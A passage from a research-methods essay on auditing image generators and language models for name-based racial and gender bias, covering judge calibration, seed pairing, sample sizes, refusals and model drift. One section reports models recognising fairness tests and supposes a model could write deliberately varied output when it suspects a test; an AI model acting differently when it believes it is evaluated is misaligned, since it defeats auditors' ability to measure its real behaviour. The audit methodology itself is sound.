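Blind rating removes some of these errors. The judge should not see the name, the CV or which arm a portrait came from, and should receive the portraits from both arms in random order. A blind judge can still see race in the picture, so the auditor can also cover the face when the judge rates clothes, and cover the clothes when the judge rates skin tone. The judge needs to see the face to rate age or competence.

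For those traits, the auditor can calibrate the judge separately for each depicted group. In the age example, correcting the Black portraits with the error rates for Black faces gives (0.45 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 50%. The same method gives 50% for the white portraits, so the false gap disappears. If the auditor instead uses the error rates for white faces throughout, the estimate for Black people falls to 36% and the false gap grows from 10 points to 14. Youden's J is 0.7 for both groups, so comparing J would not reveal that the error rates differ.

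Fiedler found an extreme case of this with language models that graded other models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using a single calibration for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Calibrating each arm separately, on a random sample of Emily's portraits and another of Lakisha's, also protects against this, without anyone having to sort the portraits by race. For perceived age, the reference should be the median estimate from a varied panel of people. For competence, a panel can only establish how competent the people in the portraits look to others, and its ratings may contain the prejudice the auditor wants to exclude.

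### One word about family income

Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, tested whether image generators associate wealth with lighter skin. Colorism is discrimination by skin tone, which can occur within a racial group as well as between groups. Before generating any portraits, they compared possible judges of skin tone on the photos Schumann and colleagues had collected, using Monk's labels as the correct answers.

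| Judge | Average error, in Monk steps | Correct band (light, medium or dark) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% |
| Best of 60 people | 1.20 | 72% |
| Average of 60 people | 1.46 | 59% |

The result does not show that models rate skin tone better than people in general. Maurya and colleagues recruited their annotators through QR codes in university buildings in Munich and scored each annotator separately. The combined ratings of the trained annotators in Schumann and colleagues' study were closer to Monk's labels than GPT-5 mini's were. The photos and labels had also been public since 2023, so they may have been in the models' training data.

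Maurya and colleagues then used three generators to make ID-style portraits of people in 210 occupations, describing each person as "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". They used a basic prompt and a stricter one that also required a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. This gave more than 2,500 usable portraits, which GPT-5 mini rated on the Monk scale.

| Generator | High income, average Monk score | Low income, average Monk score |
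|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 3.52 | 5.13 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 |

Changing "high" to "low" made the skin darker in all three generators. Overall, 96.4% of the high-income portraits fell in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69.4% of the low-income ones. The stricter prompt seemed to reduce the effect slightly, but the reduction could have been due to chance.

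GPT-5 mini's average error of 0.93 steps is large compared with these differences, but random errors would largely cancel out over hundreds of portraits. Errors that vary with income are a more serious worry. GPT-5 mini did not receive the prompts, but shabby clothes or dim lighting in a portrait might have led it to rate the same skin as darker. Maurya and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested GPT-5 mini on real photographs, not generated ones. In addition, it was rating the output of another OpenAI model, which may share its associations. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) found that biases a model introduces when it generates images of people can recur when it describes them.

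### The same association in measured colour

Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, measured skin colour from pixels, so their method does not depend on a model's rating of the picture. They generated 50 images for each of 93 stigmatised identities, such as having a disability or being poor, with three versions of Stable Diffusion. Every prompt specified daylight and a neutral background. Software located the skin, grouped its pixels by colour and averaged the three largest groups.

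| Prompt | L*, version 1.5 | L*, version 2.1 | L*, XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working class or poor | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |
| Less than a high school education | 70.3 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| All stigmatised identities, average | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| A person, no identity stated | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that newer versions associate stigma more strongly with dark skin, and this holds for particular identities. In version 1.5, portraits of poor people had skin 6 points darker than portraits of an unspecified person, and in XL the difference was 20 points. For Black people, skin lightness (L*) fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in XL. The averages give little support for the general claim, because skin in portraits of people with no stated identity darkened almost as much.

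Lighting could explain much of the result for poor people if XL tends to place them in gloomy scenes despite the request for daylight. Halving the light on a face would lower its L* from 58.3 to 43. But lighting is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini could take it into account and still rated the low-income portraits as darker.

### What this means for CVs

CVs rarely mention family income, but schools, addresses, unpaid internships and hobbies all hint at it. Both CVs in a matched pair contain the same hints, so the hints alone cannot cause a gap between the names, but they can change its size. Gemini gave all its high-income portraits skin tones in the lighter half of the Monk scale. If a private school on a CV has a similar effect, changing the name may make little difference to skin tone, and an auditor who used only such CVs might wrongly conclude that names don't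 affect the portraits. An audit should therefore include CVs that suggest different family incomes, and report the gap for each.

The class signal in a name could also affect skin tone, so a generator might give DaQuan darker skin than Jabari even if it draws both men as Black. An auditor could measure the effect of income directly by keeping the name fixed and changing only the school or address. The effect might be much weaker than in Maurya and colleagues' experiment, since a CV does not state that its owner comes from a low-income family. Signs of disadvantage also do not all shift skin tone in the same direction. Stable Diffusion XL gave people with less than a high school education lighter skin than people whose background was not described in the prompt.

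## Sampling, pairing and statistical tests

An auditor can submit the same CV to an image generator hundreds of times to see the range of portraits it produces for a name, whereas an employer reads an application once and gives one answer. If 30% of 50 portraits for Lakisha show a blazer, the true share could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower. With 200 portraits the margin is about 6 points, and with 1,000 it is about 3. Repeated runs also reveal rare results. If the generator draws a certain kind of portrait once in 100 runs, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 300 runs.

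The auditor can also pair by CV, putting every name on every CV. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do this without making employers suspicious, but a generator that starts each run in a fresh session has no record of earlier runs. Both groups then have the same schools, jobs and dates, so neither can get better CVs by chance.

### Sharing a seed

With an open model, which auditors can run themselves, two portraits can share a seed as well as a CV. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of some trait under the two names, ρ the correlation between the two names' results across seeds, and n the number of seeds. The variance of the estimated gap is

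variance = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) ÷ n

*FlowCred* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for comparing generated videos. With separate seeds, the correlation ρ between the two names' results is zero. Sharing seeds doesn't change the expected gap, but it makes the estimate less noisy if ρ is positive and noisier if ρ is negative. If both names have the same standard deviation and ρ is 0.5, 500 pairs with shared seeds estimate the gap as precisely as 1,000 pairs with separate seeds.

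Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing on a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Portraits may correlate much less than simulated economies, so an auditor would have to estimate the correlation ρ in a pilot.

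A seed fixes some features of a picture. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) generated about 46 million images with two versions of Stable Diffusion, using the same 1,024 seeds for every prompt. A classifier could identify the seed from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale pictures or pictures with a border, whatever the prompt. An object's position and size stayed much the same when only an adjective changed. In a portrait audit, a shared seed should therefore keep the style and framing fairly steady.

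Much of the picture can still change when two prompts share a seed. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) used one seed for each set of three prompts, which differed only in a word such as "person", "woman" or "man". Between the neutral and gendered versions, 36% to 43% of the picture differed, depending on the model and the gender. Objects that the prompt did not mention also changed, such as the musical instrument someone was playing.

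Some of these changes may have nothing to do with gender. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) points out that a minor edit to a prompt can produce a very different image. It uses Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses part of the model's internal processing to keep most details the same. This is useful for making test images that differ only in race or gender, but in a portrait audit it could suppress the changes in clothes and setting that the auditor wants to measure. It is better to let the pictures vary, average over many seeds and compare the result with placebo swaps.

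The starting noise can also favour a particular group. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) searched for noise that would make a neutral prompt produce a person of a chosen race and gender, and did not always find it. A small set of seeds might therefore favour white faces by chance. Using the same seeds in both arms would expose them to the same bias, but the results would still describe only those seeds.

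Using a new seed for each pair of names reduces this risk. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) describes a formula that gives every prompt its own seed, so that restarting a crashed job does not change the later pictures. An auditor could calculate seeds from the CV, the name pair and the repetition number. The two portraits must come from the same model, because different models can turn the same seed into different noise.

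The image seed also does not control the randomness of a language model that writes the description first. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shows that running text models on the same source of randomness can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them. An auditor who controls the language model could try using the same source of randomness to generate the descriptions.

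### How many portraits, and how many names?

Suppose a generator shows a blazer in 30% of portraits for one group of names and 36% for another. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none. The standard formula for the number of portraits per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64) ÷ (0.36 − 0.30)² ≈ 960

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a gap half as large, 30% against 33%, would take a sample almost four times as large.

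This calculation treats every portrait as independent, but portraits for the same name tend to be alike, since a name may sound old or belong to an actor. The within-name correlation is the share of all variation that comes from differences between names. At these rates, even a correlation of 0.05 means that a typical name's share of blazers is about 10 points above or below its group's average.

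With 50 portraits per name, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

The 960 portraits become 3,312, spread over 67 names in each arm. Other ways of dividing the work give the same power:

| Portraits per name | Design effect | Portraits per arm | Names per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 960 | 960 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1,392 | 140 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 3,312 | 67 |
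| 200 | 10.95 | 10,512 | 53 |

Adding names increases power more than adding portraits per name. With 10,000 portraits per arm, using 10 names gives about as much information as 200 independent portraits, while using 100 names gives as much as about 1,700. With fewer than 48 names per arm, no number of portraits gives 80% power. Shared seeds help little because they reduce the noise within names but not the differences between names. With ρ at 0.5 and 50 portraits per name, they reduce the number of names needed only from 67 to 58.

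Results can vary between CVs, since a name might matter more on a chemist's CV than on a nurse's. Ten CVs with five runs each are therefore better than one CV with 50 runs.

In an audit with few names, a result's significance can depend on whether the unit of analysis is the call or the name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked text models from five providers to act as venture capital investors and decide whether to fund a startup and how much to invest. The founders differed only in name and university. The study used 36 names, six for each of six origins, and a typical run made 5,400 calls to a model. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the advantage that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. This change was highly significant when every call was counted as independent (p < 0.001), but not when the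 name was the unit of analysis (p = 0.131), because 900 calls per origin could not make up for having only six names.

One simple way to analyse a portrait audit is to calculate the share of each name's portraits that show a blazer, shuffle the group labels among the names many times, and count how often the shuffled gap between groups is at least as large as the real one. With three names per group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, however many portraits the auditor generates.

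### Equal averages, unequal spread

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that a correspondence audit can find discrimination where none exists, even if its CVs are perfectly matched. An employer judges an applicant partly on the CV and partly on qualities it does not show. Suppose the employer expects those hidden qualities to be equally good on average in two groups, but more varied in one. If the employer invites everyone who clears a fixed threshold, the two groups can still pass at different rates.

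Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, uses normal distributions with variances of 1 and 2.25, which means standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. If an applicant's hidden qualities have to be at least 1 above average to make up for a weak CV, about 16% of the less varied group pass and 25% of the more varied one. The gap reverses when the CV is strong:

| CV used in the audit | Pass rate, standard deviation 1 | Pass rate, standard deviation 1.5 |
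|---|---|---|
| 1 below the threshold | 16% | 25% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| 1 above the threshold | 84% | 75% |

The employer applies the same standard to everyone, so the direction of the gap depends on the quality of the CVs the researchers chose. Heckman used this argument to question earlier live audits. In Chicago, for example, the white tester alone got the job in 19 of 197 tests, and the Black tester alone in 9.

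Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, showed how to correct for unequal spread when an audit includes CVs of different quality. In this model,

pass rate = Φ[(CV quality + γ − threshold) ÷ σ]

Here Φ converts a standardised score into a probability, σ is the spread of the hidden qualities, and γ is the bonus or penalty the employer gives the group. For the comparison group, γ is 0 and σ is 1. A larger σ reduces the effect of CV quality, so comparing that effect between the groups gives their relative spread.

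Suppose improving the CV in the first row of the table by half a unit raises the pass rate from 15.9% to 30.9% in one group and from 25.2% to 36.9% in the other. On the standardised scale, these are increases of 0.50 and 0.33. Their ratio, 1.5, is the relative spread. Multiplying the second group's standardised scores by 1.5 makes them equal to the first group's, so γ is zero and the employer did not discriminate.

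The correction assumes that a better CV adds the same amount to perceived productivity in both groups. An employer who discounts a degree because a Black applicant earned it would violate this assumption. Researchers can partly test the assumption by checking whether several CV features give the same ratio.

Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. The uncorrected penalty for a Black-sounding name was 3.0 percentage points. The part due to valuing Black applicants less was larger, at 5.4 to 8.6 points depending on the specification, though with standard errors of about 4 points. Hidden qualities seemed to vary 15% to 37% more among Black applicants, which partly offset the penalty, but this difference in variation was not statistically significant. It would also be another explanation for Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that a better CV helped white applicants more.

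Other results have held up less well. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied a correction to the ten studies with suitable data. The housing estimates remained robust, but just over half of the hiring estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

A portrait audit can avoid much of this problem. A callback is a single yes or no, but several hundred portraits of the same applicant show how much the results vary. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes such as prices, and a portrait has several continuous outcomes, including skin lightness and apparent age. Suppose that Emily and Lakisha both look 34 on average, with standard deviations of 4 and 6 years. About 7% of Emily's portraits and 16% of Lakisha's would look over 40. An auditor who recorded only "over 40"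 might conclude that the generator makes Lakisha look older on average, when it only gives her a wider range of ages.

The auditor should therefore report the average and the spread for each trait, calculating the spread within each name and CV before averaging. The judge's random errors also add to the spread. If the true standard deviation is 4 years for both names, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 2 years for white faces and 5 for Black faces, the measured values will be about 4.5 and 6.4. The auditor can measure this error by having the same judge rate some portraits more than once.

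### Refusals that differ between arms

Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 requests for each name, and the generator refuses 20 for Emily and 120 for Lakisha. Of the portraits it returns, 40% show a blazer for each name. Clothing appears not to differ by name, but nobody knows what the 140 missing portraits would have shown.

The auditor can calculate the extremes by assuming that either none or all of the missing portraits would have included a blazer. Emily's share would be between 39.2% and 41.2%, and Lakisha's between 35.2% and 47.2%. The true gap could be anything from 6 points in Emily's favour to 8 points in Lakisha's.

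Two other comparisons don't require guessing what the missing portraits would have shown. The refusal rate is 10 percentage points higher for Lakisha than for Emily, which is itself a difference in treatment. Including refusals, 39.2% of requests for Emily and 35.2% of requests for Lakisha produced a portrait with a blazer. Software that repeats a request until it succeeds would hide both differences.

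Facchini had a similar problem with badly formatted replies. Only 251 of about 248,400 replies broke the required format, but in one model's run they were concentrated at certain hours and among certain founders, so discarding them would have removed mainly founders with minority names and non-elite degrees. Facchini used a fixed rule to recover a decision from every reply. This hardly mattered, because the bad replies changed that model's results by at most 0.007 standard deviations.

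Excluding founders who received no money would have mattered much more. Among funded founders, the average advantage of an elite university fell from €30,435 with one DeepSeek model to €9,403 with its successor. An auditor who looked only at this group would have reported an improvement, even though the gap in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

### Many traits, and gaps close to zero

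A portrait has many traits to compare. If an auditor tests ten independent traits at the 5% level and the generator treats both groups alike, there is a 40% chance that at least one trait will appear significant. The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. With ten traits, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on until one fails. In Facchini's study, the correction raised the p-value for French names from 0.015 to 0.131.

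*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* compared the gender, race and age of faces from eight generators with those of the world population. It found significant differences in 23 of 24 tests, far more than the roughly one that chance alone would produce.

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be large if the sample was too small to detect it. An auditor needs an equivalence test to show that two groups receive nearly the same treatment. Before generating any portraits, the auditor decides which gaps are too small to matter, such as those below 6 percentage points. The generator passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −6 and +6 points. With a true share of 30% in both arms, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,000 portraits per arm, before adjusting for the design effect.

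The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin. Facchini tested whether nine of GPT-4.1's preferences had changed over the year, and could rule out a change of 0.20 standard deviations or more for five of them, but could not rule out a change of 0.10 or more for any.

### How long a result lasts

Facchini's main finding is that an audit can go out of date without notice. GPT-4.1 had the same dated model name in both years and received identical prompts, but the overall pattern of its preferences changed (p = 0.005). No single preference changed significantly when the name was the unit of analysis. The advantage for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Four of the nine preferences, including this one, changed at least four times as much over the year as in the following five weeks.

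The 2025 records do not show which model answered, so Facchini cannot say whether OpenAI replaced the model or changed how it ran. The broader bias was more stable than any single measurement of it. Founders from elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs across the five providers.

A year after the September 2025 tests, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog but not in the model's replies. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

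Conditions can change during a run. When Facchini tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026, the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the other 20 took 18. The spread of its investments for identical founders was also wider than in September, at €65,000 compared with €38,000. If an auditor generated all of Emily's portraits first and then all of Lakisha's, a change like this could look like an effect of the name. Generating the portraits in random order prevents this confusion.

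An open model that the auditor stores and runs does not change in this way. If a commercial service uses a language model to write the description, the provider might update either that model or the image generator without changing the other.

### A complete protocol

The numbers below assume a 6-point gap and a within-name correlation of 0.05, as in the example above.

1. Choose one main question, such as whether replacing a white name with a Black one changes how often the portrait shows a blazer. List the other traits, and decide which differences merely show that the generator recognised the name. Set the smallest gap worth detecting and the equivalence margin, then publish the plan with a date before generating any portraits.

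2. Choose the generator and the route to it. If a language model writes the description, arrange to save that text. Turn off memory and web search where possible.

3. Select about 70 names per group, matched on perceived class and age. Test how the system itself interprets them, and remove any that belong to famous people. Pair names within each group for placebo swaps.

4. Write at least ten CVs covering different jobs and hinting at different family incomes. Use every CV with every name, and once more without a name.

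5. Run a pilot with about 20 names per group and 20 portraits per name. Use it to estimate the share of blazers, the within-name correlation and the refusal rate, then recalculate the sample size. Plant a known difference in some of the prompts to check that the audit can find it. Keep the pilot portraits out of the main results.

6. Generate about 50 portraits per name, five from each of ten CVs. Start a fresh session each time and mix all names and CVs in random order. With an open model, give the two names in each pair the same seeds, and use new seeds for the next pair.

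7. Save every reply, including refusals, errors and requests for more information. Do not repeat a request until it succeeds. Record the time, the settings, the exact prompt, the model requested and, if the service reports it, the model that answered.

8. Remove names and CVs from the files and give the portraits to the judges in random order. Have people label a random sample from each arm, and use those labels to correct the judges' errors separately for each arm.

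9. Calculate an average for each name, and compare the groups with names as the unit of analysis. Report the size of the gap with a confidence interval, the spread within names, and the size of the placebo swaps. Apply the Holm correction to the secondary traits, and use the equivalence test before describing any gap as negligible.

10. Compare refusal rates between the arms, and calculate how far the missing portraits could change the result.

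11. Report each generator separately. Balestri's images were 61.5% women overall, a figure that hides the two generators' opposite defaults.

12. Put the date and the model version on the results. Repeat part of the audit after about five weeks to see how much the results vary, and run it again whenever the provider announces a change or the recorded model name is different.

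## What audits of text models given CVs show about the design

Researchers have run the full correspondence design on language models that read CVs. They submit matched CVs under different names and record a score, a salary estimate or a yes-or-no answer. Like a callback, each of these outcomes is a judgement of the applicant. The audits' results differ on which groups the models favour, and some of the likely reasons would also affect an audit of portraits.

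### Scoring a CV and writing one

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, ran two tests of GPT-3.5 with the same 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. In the first test, GPT-3.5 scored ten CVs, one per occupation, from 1 to 100. It scored each CV under each name 50 times for each of three questions, which produced 48,000 scores. CVs with white names scored about one point higher than those with Asian, Black and Hispanic names when the question was about overall quality, but race made no significant difference when it was about interviewing or hiring the applicant.

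Then they gave GPT-3.5 only a name and asked it to write the CV, ten times per name. Women's CVs listed about 16 months less experience than men's. Of the 80 CVs for Asian names, 15 included study and work in Asia, although the prompt specified that the person was applying for a job in the United States. No CV for a white or Black name included study or work abroad. One CV for a Hispanic woman listed a green card.

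Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models showed more and larger biases when writing CVs than when scoring them. Score differences in points are hard to compare with CV differences in months, but the pattern makes sense, because a model has to invent far more when it writes a CV from only a name than when it scores a finished one. Making a portrait from a full CV falls in between, because the CV specifies the applicant's education and jobs but not their face or clothes. A model that gives almost equal scores to CVs under two names may therefore still produce very different portraits for them.

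In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a CV and a transcript of interview answers. They changed names, titles and pronouns to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. All eight models they tested rated women moderately higher than men, and most rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The pattern persisted with GPT-3.5 when they reworded the instructions, left out the interviews or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

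Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group. They used full names, chosen with a statistical model for how strongly they signalled a group. Tonneau and colleagues found far lower rates for first names alone.

In a different test, Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications, but the differences between groups in GPT-3.5's ratings hardly changed. A simple classifier could still predict race and gender from what remained. A model that ignores names would pass a name-swapping audit even if it responded to the remaining clues. Similarly, an image generator that never receives the name might draw a woman because the CV mentions a women's rugby club, and the audit would find no gap because it would draw her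 whichever name was on the CV.

### Has the direction of bias reversed?

Gao and colleagues modelled their audit on Kline, Rose and Walters's field experiment with large employers. For each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of otherwise identical applicants, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. Fourteen models then decided, one applicant at a time, whether to offer a phone interview, giving 24,024 pairs per model.

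GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of those results remain significant after correcting for the number of models. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

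Only the pairs that received different answers contribute to these gaps. GPT-3.5 treated the two applicants alike in 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396, it chose the white applicant 953 times and the Black applicant 443 times:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

Two generated portraits are almost never identical, so an auditor has to pick a trait, such as a blazer, and count the pairs in which only one applicant has it.

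Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality into the opposite bias, then partly back. This is plausible, but they compared newer models with only one older model, and other audits of GPT-3.5 do not all agree with theirs. Armstrong and colleagues found a slight preference for white names on one question out of three, while Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants higher. The three teams used different versions of GPT-3.5, jobs and questions, so the direction of the gap may depend on the task as much as on the model's age.

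For portraits, an old result is therefore a poor guide to a new generator's bias, even to its direction. To show that image generators have improved, researchers need to give the old and new versions the same CVs, names and request.

### The name and the words around it

Real CVs often describe the applicant as well as naming them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in names, titles, pronouns and a clause about the applicant's affiliations. Men's versions also used words such as "decisive", and women's versions used words such as "empathetic".

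Five models, most of them well behind current ones, estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role.

To find out whether the models were responding to the name or the adjectives, Keita and colleagues crossed the two in 300 CVs. Some versions paired a man's name with the descriptions from the women's versions, and others did the reverse. These are the changes in estimated salary when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter:

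| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Descriptions from men's versions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

When the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training, the man's name raised the salary significantly only in Llama, but the descriptions raised it in all four models.

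A system that writes a description before drawing a portrait adds such words itself, as ChatGPT did in Memon and colleagues' pilot. An auditor who can prompt the image model directly could cross names and descriptions in the same way, saving the descriptions written for Emily and for Lakisha and submitting each under both names. If the blazer appears with one description and not the other, regardless of the name, the gap comes from the language model.

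Keita and colleagues also asked four models to identify the applicant's group in 504 CV versions. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A comparison of Black and white applicants is therefore partly a comparison between a group the models recognise and one they usually don't. An image generator may also infer no race from "Emily" and draw its default person, who will usually look white anyway.

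### A large audit that found no demographic gap

The format of the question might also decide an audit's result. Lukk (2026) found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

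For each of the three fields, the researchers used 12 profiles and 40 names, five for each combination of race and gender, and put every name on every profile. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked profiles in groups of four, with ties allowed. The 36 planned contrasts compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names each with white names, and women's names with men's, in every field and response format. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

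In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points. The models rated Black names 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half of Lukk's figure of 0.090. That difference would have been barely significant if it had been the only test. In a small rerun with reasoning switched on, two of the models showed almost no difference in ratings.

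Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests, with the published effects as margins, to show that the gaps were small and not just hard to detect. In hiring, they ruled out a rating advantage as large as Lukk's. Their first hiring rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 places, so they added 12,000 ranked applications, and with the larger sample they could rule it out. They disclose that they added these applications after seeing the first result. The lending and triage rankings remained too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

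They also reran Lukk's materials on the five models. Both estimates went in the same direction as the published results, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may therefore come from those materials, or from Lukk's requirement that models rank applicants without ties.

### Planted disparities

An audit may find no bias because the system is fair or because the audit can't detect bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, notes that studies of CV scoring rarely check which explanation applies. Vohra and Ravikiran checked by adding gaps of known size to their triage rankings and seeing whether the usual analysis detected them.

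| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates track the sizes of the planted gaps, but the analysis could distinguish only the two larger gaps from zero. This shows that the audit would have detected a large bias, but it is little evidence of whether the audit could detect one as small as the bias in dispute.

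A portrait audit can do the same. If 40% of the portraits in each arm show a blazer, and the auditor replaces a random tenth of Emily's portraits with pictures known to show one, Emily's share should rise to 46% (0.9 × 40 + 10), and the analysis should report a gap of about 6 points. This tests the judge and the statistics. To test the generator as well, the auditor can instead add "wearing a blazer" to a tenth of Emily's requests. If the gap is smaller than 6 points, the generator is not following some of the instructions, and it may respond weakly to a name too.

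### Tests that the models recognised

In some of the ranking tasks, Vohra and Ravikiran repeated one profile under names from four races, which made the purpose of the audit obvious. In others, they disguised it by giving the four names to profiles of different quality. They rotated the names across many groups so that each race appeared equally often with every level of quality and in every position. As controls, they varied only a hobby or neighbourhood on a repeated profile, or used different profiles whose names all came from one race and gender.

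In a separate session, the researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for. They either offered a list of possible answers, including a test of fairness, or let the model answer in its own words.

| Four applications to rank | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described one unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Same profile, four races | 100% | 89% |
| Same profile, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
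| Different profiles, four races | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, one race and gender | 74% | 5% |

The models ranked all four applicants equally every time the profiles were otherwise identical, including when only a hobby differed. A tie is the natural answer to four copies of the same CV, so it shows neither that a model is hiding a racial preference nor that it has none. Only the disguised tasks could measure a preference.

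A portrait audit is harder to recognize as a test if it sends only one CV per session. When asked to describe the task in their own words, the models never called a single application a fairness test. But drawing an applicant from a CV is an unusual request, and a language model that identified it as a possible test could write a deliberately varied description for the image model. An auditor can check the saved descriptions for this and ask an open question about the purpose of the request in a new session.

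The list of answers also inflated recognition, since the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the groups that contained no demographic contrast. A judge of portraits could similarly say yes too often if the auditor asks whether an applicant looks "unprofessional". Including portraits that should not prompt a yes would show how often this happens.

### List position and unequal CVs

In the disguised rankings, the first applicant on the list gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference could be due to chance, so position mattered about as much as any demographic effect. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), which gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a male name and one with a female name, also found that most models tended to choose whichever came first.

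Position could affect the results if an auditor asks for several applicants in one picture or shows a judge two portraits side by side. Generating and rating portraits one at a time avoids this problem. If the comparison has to be direct, each name should appear equally often in each position.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found a mistake in one of their own checks, in which they reworded the instructions and reran some of the hiring applications. One new wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the schedule that matched names to CVs had given the Black names weaker CVs. In the original test, those CVs averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the CVs with white names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the names on the same CVs, the effect shrank to 0.01.

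An auditor who generates portraits for only some combinations of name and CV could make the same error. If Lakisha's name appeared more often on a nurse's CV and Emily's on an accountant's, blazers generated because of the accountant's CV would look like an effect of race. This can happen even when the auditor plans to use every combination equally often, because the generator may refuse some of the requests.

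### From a portrait to a decision

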